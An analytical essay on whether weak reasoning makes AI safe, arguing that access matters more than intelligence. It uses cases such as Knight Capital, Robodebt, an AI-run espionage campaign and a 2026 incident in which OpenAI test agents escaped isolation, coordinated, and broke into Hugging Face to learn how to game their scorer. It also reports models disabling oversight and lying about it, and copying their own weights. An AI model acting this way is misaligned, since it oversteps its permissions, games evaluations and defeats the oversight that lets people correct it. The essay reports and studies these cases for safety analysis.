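If Searle is right, a computer that only runs a program won't come to resent its owners or long for freedom, which removes one reason to fear AI. Arthur Samuel made much the same point in 1960, when he denied that machines have a will.

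The usual reply is that a homing missile has no desires either. The physicist Max Tegmark points out that nobody with a heat-seeking missile behind them would feel safe because machines can't have goals. A sensor in the missile's nose measures the direction of the target's hot exhaust. If that direction stays constant while the distance shrinks, the two will collide, so the missile only has to turn whenever the direction changes. A common rule is

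sideways acceleration = N × closing speed × rate at which the direction changes

where N is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. The pilot may climb or dive, but the missile corrects its course each time. The American Sidewinder did this in the 1950s without a digital computer. Norbert Wiener and two colleagues had already argued in 1943 that a torpedo that seeks its target is a purposeful machine, because it uses information about its errors to reduce them.

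Searle can answer that the purpose belongs to the engineers who built the missile and the pilot who fired it, and that the missile "wants" to hit the aircraft only in a manner of speaking. This is a reasonable point about the word, but it doesn't make the missile less dangerous. In a passage that Olle Häggström quotes on the Oxford University Press blog, Searle himself calls it easy to imagine "robots being programmed by a conscious mind to kill every recognizable human". Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, likewise summarises Searle's view as an assurance that computers pose no danger unless people misuse them. Such misuse is a large part of what people fear from AI.

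The number of possible misusers grows with the number of users. If one person in ten million wants to kill as many people as possible, a system with a thousand users will probably have no such user, but one with 500 million will have about 50. Most of the 50 will lack the skill or patience to do anything, but a company can still increase the danger from harmful intent by selling more subscriptions, even if the model's own goals stay the same.

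A machine may also pursue an aim that nobody chose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a game. During training the coin was always in the same place. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old location. Its training had rewarded both "get the coin" and "go to that place", and it had learned the wrong one. In another experiment, feedback from people made AI systems better at convincing them that an answer was correct but no better at finding correct answers. The systems in both experiments failed to do what their trainers intended, and this doesn't require them to want anything in Searle's sense.

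The agent that missed the coin was harmless. In a more worrying experiment in the same report, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some disabled a simulated oversight system and later made false statements about it. But the instruction came close to asking for ruthlessness, so the experiment is better evidence that a user can give a model a dangerous purpose than that a model will develop one unprompted.

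*Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that Searle hardly engages with Bostrom's ideas. MIRI has long warned about superintelligence, so it is not neutral, but the criticism is fair because Bostrom's argument does not depend on whether machines are conscious.

### Power without intelligence

The example of the leader with the launch codes comes from Gary Marcus's *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, written in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. Marcus wrote that "the critical variable is not intelligence but power", and that power often amounts to access. He argued that one idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world. Although he did not expect language models to lead to superintelligence, he worried about what he called mediocre AI, which is unreliable but widely used and increasingly connected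 to the outside world. His example was Adept, a company that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate any software. Adept did not last long as an independent competitor, but agents that operate software have since become ordinary products.

Access to the nuclear codes can largely make up for poor reasoning, but only because other people have already done so much reasoning. Thousands of physicists and engineers designed the weapons. The codes only prove to the military that an order comes from the president, and trained officers then carry it out. Those officers can refuse, so a person who reasons poorly has this power only as long as others obey. In 1974 the American defence secretary, James Schlesinger, was worried about President Nixon's state of mind and reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on an unusual order.

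Computers usually follow instructions more readily than people do. A server that receives the right password does not check whether the user is thinking rationally. When an organisation replaces clerks and technicians with software, it removes people who might have noticed a strange instruction and asked about it. The same access then becomes more dangerous when a person or program with poor judgement has it.

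In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) notes that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Most of us would say he was the most powerful. His career also shows how a person can gain access. In 1922 he became general secretary of the Communist Party, which looked like a dull administrative job, and he used it to appoint his supporters throughout the party. Stalin was not stupid, but his rivals had compared themselves with him on the wrong abilities. Leon Trotsky, who was the better writer and speaker, considered him a mediocrity and ended up in exile.

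### A reassuring use of the same distinction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree with Marcus that power matters more than intelligence, but they draw a much calmer conclusion. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people remained in charge. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People have a great deal of it because they use tools, and AI is one more tool. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI.

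A diagram in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay shows two views of how growing capability might lead to loss of control. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the blogger dkalish explains that people who fear superintelligence treat a more capable system as a more powerful one, so they ask how to control it once it is powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor think society can intervene earlier, by deciding how much power a capable system gets. They recommend methods that engineers already use for other machines, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires.

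In slides for a talk with the same title, Narayanan says of our preparedness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track." He expects that most human work will eventually consist of telling AI systems what to do and keeping them under control, much as machines changed most jobs in the industrial revolution.

This argument assumes that people with AI can at least match AI alone, but not that AI will remain a poor reasoner in general. In chess this assumption is no longer true, since a human partner now adds little or nothing to the best programs. Narayanan replies that most tasks aren't like chess, because there is less room to improve on what people already do or because nobody has the knowledge needed to do better. Medical researchers, for instance, often have to wait for the results of a trial, however clever they are.

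Marcus therefore disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how people hand out access. Marcus saw companies connecting unreliable software to everything they could. Narayanan and Kapoor see hospitals, courts and power companies that adopt new technology slowly, because mistakes have serious consequences and the rules are strict. Both descriptions are true of some organisations. But the cautious ones don't protect us from the careless ones if their systems are connected.

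### Capability leads to access

The table lists capability and access separately, but each affects the other. People give more access to useful systems. Few people want an assistant that asks for a password every time it opens a document, and a company that pays for an agent will want it to do as much as possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts economic and strategic pressure of this kind, and says that firms may cut back on safeguards that are expensive or slow to develop, including limits on access.

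As a result, a system can become more reliable and more dangerous at the same time. Suppose a better model makes half as many serious mistakes per decision, and its owners therefore let it make three times as many decisions. The expected number of serious mistakes is then 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times what it was before.

Sceptics can also argue from this dependence that if machines always reason badly, they will be less useful, so people will give them less access, which will make them safer. This argument has considerable merit. A hospital would not let a program write prescriptions if it knew that the program often confused milligrams with grams. But organisations give access to whatever is useful at a particular job, and a system can be excellent at that job while reasoning poorly about everything else. They may also accept a mediocre system because it is cheap, or trust a fluent one more than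 it deserves. The argument holds only if people judge machines accurately before anything serious goes wrong.

A capable system may also obtain access that nobody meant to give it, as some AI agents did in 2026. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might persuade poorly informed users to grant them more resources and permissions. In a laboratory study that the international report describes, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that training produces) to new servers. This shows that a model can take such a step, but the researchers had left it a way to do so.

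Even a simple program may have more access than its owner realises, because access to one account often gives access to others. Many websites reset passwords by emailing the user a link. An assistant with permission only to read and delete a user's email could therefore get into her online shop, tax account and perhaps her bank, and delete the messages that would have warned her. To find out what the assistant can reach, somebody has to follow every connection from each account to the next.

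### Does access stay in human hands?

People can probably keep control of access, because they own the computers, issue the passwords and write the permissions. Banks have long required a second person to approve large payments, which protects them from both dishonest and careless clerks. During most of the trading day, American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, a broad index of share prices, falls by 7%. The halt takes effect even if nobody knows whether the cause is panic, fraud or a faulty program. Temporary passwords can expire after an hour unless a person renews them.

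Companies also have their own reasons to be careful. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving taxi company, lost its permits in California after an accident in 2023, and General Motors gave up the taxi business the following year. Regulators were able to take away the cars' access to the streets without knowing how well the cars reasoned.

But this kind of control works best when the harm is visible, somebody can identify its cause, and one authority can stop it. The taxis were on public roads, where the city's residents could see and film them. The public can't see an agent that works inside a company's own network, and a regulator may not know that it exists. oliviahelens adds in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that early effects may be gradual even if later ones are not. Past decades of careful adoption are some evidence that adoption will stay careful over the next decade, but they don't guarantee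 it.

People may also keep formal control but stop using it. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that on Narayanan's own view AI could take over most of the decisions of someone like Tim Cook, then the head of Apple. The executive could still overrule the AI, but that right would be of little use if he no longer followed the business closely enough to know when the AI was wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a version of this problem. They say that a person who has to approve every action an AI takes tends either to approve everything without checking or to lose business to rivals who don't require approval, so they prefer automatic limits and monitoring.

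Stix and colleagues are more pessimistic. They expect that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough capability and access to cause loss of control. A misaligned aim or a malfunction would then be enough to trigger it. They consider it highly unlikely that we would never face such a threat. Even a small yearly risk adds up over a long enough period. If the yearly probability stays at 1%, the chance of at least one such event reaches one half after 69 years. At 0.01%, that takes about 6,900 years, and people would surely have changed the systems by then. How much this matters depends on the yearly probability, which Stix and colleagues do not estimate. Their practical advice, which includes giving AI systems the least access they need and preparing emergency plans, is sensible at either figure.

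Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend least privilege, so optimists and pessimists agree about much of what to do. They differ on whether companies and governments will keep limiting access when doing so costs them money, and whether people could still withdraw access after relying on the system for years. An electricity company can cancel an agent's passwords in a minute, but if it has laid off the people who ran its control room, it may take years to train replacements.

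## Recorded harm from limited systems

For years, automated systems have had access to money, government powers and other people's computers. Regulators, courts and companies have recorded some of what went wrong, so we can compare the harm these systems did with how well they reasoned.

### Simple rules with wide access

Knight Capital was an American firm that traded shares for customers. One of its programs, a router, took each customer's order and sent smaller orders to the stock exchanges until it had filled the original. On 1 August 2012 the router stopped detecting when an order was filled, so it kept sending more. The American market regulator, the SEC (2013), found that in the first 45 minutes of trading the router sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight traded over 397 million shares and lost more than $460 million.

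In 2005 Knight moved some code and broke a function that nobody was meant to use but that was still in the router. In late July 2012 staff installed new code incorrectly, and some customers' orders then triggered the broken function. A clerk who had already sent ten thousand orders for one customer would have stopped to ask why, but the router had no way to detect that anything was unusual.

Another of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. Knight also lacked adequate automatic checks, which would not have required a machine that understands markets. The SEC found that the firm did not adequately check orders just before they reached the market, for example by comparing the orders leaving the router with those going in, and that it had not linked the account that was filling with unwanted shares to automatic limits on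 its total exposure.

The losses nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Investors rescued it within a week, and a rival took it over the following year. The damage was largely confined to Knight, and much of the money it lost went to the other parties to its trades.

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme for recovering overpaid benefits, worked more slowly and hurt far more people. The benefits depend on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for a much longer period. The scheme spread that total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

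Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The program averages her A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights, which gives A$500 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned, it calculates that she was overpaid A$250 in each of the 13 fortnights and owes A$3,250, although she owes nothing. To prove this, she might have to find payslips from years earlier.

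Australia's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people from July 2015 to November 2019, Mortgage Business reports. The government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). Mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the royal commission into the scheme, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

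A program that divides a total by 26 is hardly artificial intelligence, but it still caused harm, which shows that poor reasoning does not by itself make a machine safe.

The scheme's faults were also known. Tribunals rejected income averaging in numerous cases, and officials ignored serious questions about whether the scheme was legal. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's banking regulator, notes that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued for almost three more years. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. In 2020 the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement and reduced every debt based on averaging to zero.

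Australian officials had years to find their mistake, compared with 45 minutes for Knight's staff. The extra time did not help the people who received the notices, because those with the authority to stop the scheme chose to continue it. It is fair to blame the officials and call the program only their tool, but the program let them pursue hundreds of thousands of people without anyone first checking whether they owed money.

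### A spying campaign run mostly by a model

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group attacked about thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It succeeded in a few cases and took private data.

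People chose the targets and misled the model about the purpose of its work. The model then did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. At its busiest, the model made thousands of requests, often several a second, a rate no human team could have matched.

The model also made mistakes that hindered the attackers, sometimes inventing login details and claiming to have obtained secrets that were already public. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but its size depends on how easily someone can check the results. An invented password fails the first time anyone tries it, while it takes someone who knows the subject to find out that a "secret" document has been on a public website for years. A model that is often wrong can therefore still be useful to spies if most of its mistakes are easy to catch.

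The figures come from a company's report on the misuse of its own product, and the model's share of the work doesn't measure how much of the skill it supplied. Choosing whom to spy on may take an hour and matter more than a week of searching files. Still, the people set the aim and corrected the mistakes, so the model did not need to be better at spying than they were.

Anthropic limited the damage because it could see how the group was using its model. Over ten days it banned the accounts it identified and warned the affected organisations. It could not have done this if the group had run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers.

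### Novices in a biology laboratory

Many people worry that AI could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this fear in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to make doesn't cause disease.

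The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference is too small to show that AI helped or hindered them.

The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%), though this too could be chance. They also got further on average, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice couldn't tell. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Someone learning to keep cells free of contamination probably gains more from watching a person do it than from reading even an accurate description.

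The result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the lower rates they saw, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the central sequence by 1.32, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. Among 1,000 novices, that would mean about 87 successes instead of 66, with a plausible range from about 46 to 155.

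The trial also simplified the tasks and gave participants an equipped laboratory and most of the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But the models date from mid-2025, and someone with real training might get much more out of them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The result is good evidence that a model's success on written biology tests does not carry over directly to a beginner's success in the laboratory.

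### Persuasion by volume

In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

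The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters, letting them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still won by 4.1 points. But when the researchers made it write messages of about 50 words and take about a minute and a half over each, as the debaters did, its advantage disappeared.

Normally the AI wrote nearly 300 words in under a second and made about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 when the researchers slowed it down. The number of claims predicted how far people changed their minds better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could barely tell which persuaders were giving them false information. So the AI needed arguments only about as good as a world champion's, but many more of them.

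In another experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Conversations with AI raised the average donation by about 21p, compared with about 7p for professional fundraisers. The same ability would also be useful for fraud.

The effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was gone after four and a half months. Even so, someone who wants to swindle a pensioner may only need to persuade her for an afternoon. The participants were volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, typically of 14 minutes, and most voters would not give a stranger's messages that much attention.

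### Agents that left their test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran the agents in environments meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Agents given those tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

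Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which let the group do things that no single agent could have done.

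According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of code and obtained passwords and keys to its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes access to a limited set of internal data and says that the company found no tampering with the models and data it offers to the public. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents had permission to change code as well as read it.

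METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of contacting each other, they had found a way to produce answers the scorer would mark correct. They withheld these answers because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never added that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

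The agents' assumption was reasonable because it came from a published description of the test. But although they were extremely good at breaking into computers, they were poor at judging when to stop. An employee given an impossible task would normally report it, but the agents kept going for days and took part in the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about earlier activity by agents in the same kind of test, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to halt it. OpenAI took the affected software offline on 5 July after an outage, then resumed testing two days later. The break-in peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on the 16th without knowing who was responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that the next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face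 as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not conclude until the 20th that its own agents were probably behind the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents had also got into the systems of users of at least two other services.

OpenAI's monitoring therefore did little to limit the damage. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face found the intruders, removed them and replaced the stolen passwords. Commercial models refused to analyse the records of the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model and finished in hours work that would usually take days.

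OpenAI could remove confidential information from METR's account of the investigation, though METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing. The investigators also relied on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read much of the material because there was so much of it.

An OpenAI agent also got past the controls on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It reached non-public files, but there is no sign that it reached patients' records, according to *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (The Hacker News, 2026). *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) mentions that training or testing agents also led to access to a research organisation's private data and changes to another organisation's database.

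### Attacks since the summer

Outside attackers now use agents too. Townsend's *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (September 2026) describes an investigation by Spain's data protection agency into a reported breach in which an AI agent allegedly gained access to personal data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainalysis Warns Customers After “Offensive Agentic” Security Incident* reports that Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, said at the end of October that an attacker using AI agents had obtained its customers' names and email addresses. The company had no evidence that the attacker had reached its investigations or customers' passwords.

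AI companies have also been targets. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) states that agents reportedly got into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in less than 12 hours. *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (The Hacker News, 2026) states that the search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous AI attacker in December, but that related attacks obtained passwords or keys to cloud accounts at two other companies.

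Nobody has a complete count of cases in which AI agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. Manifold Security, which sells protection against such incidents, lists 59 publicly reported cases between July 2025 and September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that companies took a median of 70 days to disclose them, and that the exact model and version were disclosed in only 12% of the cases. Without knowing the model, outsiders can't tell whether a weak system or a strong one did the harm.

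### Are these cases alarming or reassuring?

| Case | What was lost | What limited the loss | Was the system worse than people at the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | $460 million | The faulty trading lasted 45 minutes and used one firm's money | Yes, it could not tell when to stop |
| Robodebt | Money, health and possibly lives | A court ruling and a settlement, after four years | Yes, it mistook irregular earnings for steady ones |
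| Spying campaign | Private data from a few organisations | Anthropic banned the accounts | At some steps, though it was much faster |
| Biology trial | Nothing | Few novices could finish, with or without AI | Often wrong on details, and it had no hands |
| Persuasion experiments | Nothing | The effects mostly faded | No, and at its normal speed it was better |
| Hugging Face | Code, passwords and internal data | The agents' narrow aim and the victim's response | Not at breaking in, but poor at knowing when to stop |

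Those who find these cases alarming can point out that the simplest system hurt the most people. Robodebt's program could do little more than arithmetic, but it issued debts to more than 400,000 people because the government had given it their records and the power to do so. Knight's router had no knowledge of shares. Both programs caused harm without outwitting anyone, so people's better reasoning did not protect them.

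Those who find AI's limits reassuring can reply that none of these cases was a catastrophe. Knight found new investors, Australia cancelled the debts, and Hugging Face replaced its passwords. The deaths of people who had received debt notices are a terrible exception to these recoveries, but even the worst case was far from endangering millions of lives. In the two experiments that directly tested feared misuses, AI gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory, and its influence on opinions mostly wore off.

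The absence of a catastrophe is real evidence, but it sets only a loose limit on the risk. If each of Manifold's 59 incidents had an independent one-in-twenty chance of becoming catastrophic, we would still see no catastrophe about 5% of the time. By the usual statistical standard, the count therefore rules out only chances higher than one in twenty. The true chance was surely much lower for most of these incidents, because the agents had no access to anything that could kill many people. But they could gain such access without learning to reason better. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing personally for Planned Obsolescence, calls it "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last one we get. This is a judgement about where the technology is going, and we can't confirm or refute it from the damage so far.

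A second reply is that the newest cases don't involve inferior systems. The agents that reached Hugging Face found weaknesses in commercial software that its makers had not known about, which very few people can do. Someone who believes that only good reasoners are dangerous can therefore accept this attack as evidence for that view. This is a fair defence of the inference from inferiority to safety, but it requires the sceptic to give up the premise that AI reasons worse than people, at least for this task, and without that premise the inference gives no reason to think these agents are safe. The sceptic could keep the premise by counting the agents as inferior because they judged so badly when to stop, but that would mean inferior reasoners broke into a well-defended company.

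Knight and Robodebt are better tests of the inference, since nobody would claim that either program reasoned as well as a person. They show that poor reasoners can do large-scale harm, but not that they can do *catastrophic* harm, because neither program controlled anything that could cause it.

### Capability, intent and access in these cases

The weakest step in a task often determined how much a system's capability helped. In the biology trial, AI seems to have helped people grow cells. If it raised success at that step from 55% to 69% and changed nothing else, the chance of completing all three central tasks would rise by only a quarter, from 6.6% to about 8.2%. A trial of 153 people would almost certainly not detect a change that small. The spies had people to help at the steps where their model was weak, and the Hugging Face agents could help one another.

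Systems can cause harm without anyone intending it. Nobody meant Knight's router to buy billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares, and OpenAI only wanted a measurement. But intent affected how much damage was done. The Hugging Face agents were looking for information about a scorer, and an employee there told Fortune (2026) that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things". With the same access, someone who wanted to destroy data, as the makers of the NotPetya worm did, could have done far more damage. The spying campaign shows that a model's training may offer little protection if users can mislead it about their aims.

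The systems' access best explains the scale of the harm, and limiting it would have helped in every case that did real damage. Knight could have stopped its router with a check that compared two numbers. Officials could have asked employers for payslips before sending debt notices.

Such precautions are much easier to take when the system cannot look for ways around them. Before the market opened, Knight could have listed everything its router could do. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI closed the weaknesses it knew about, but by 8 July its agents had found another way onto the internet.
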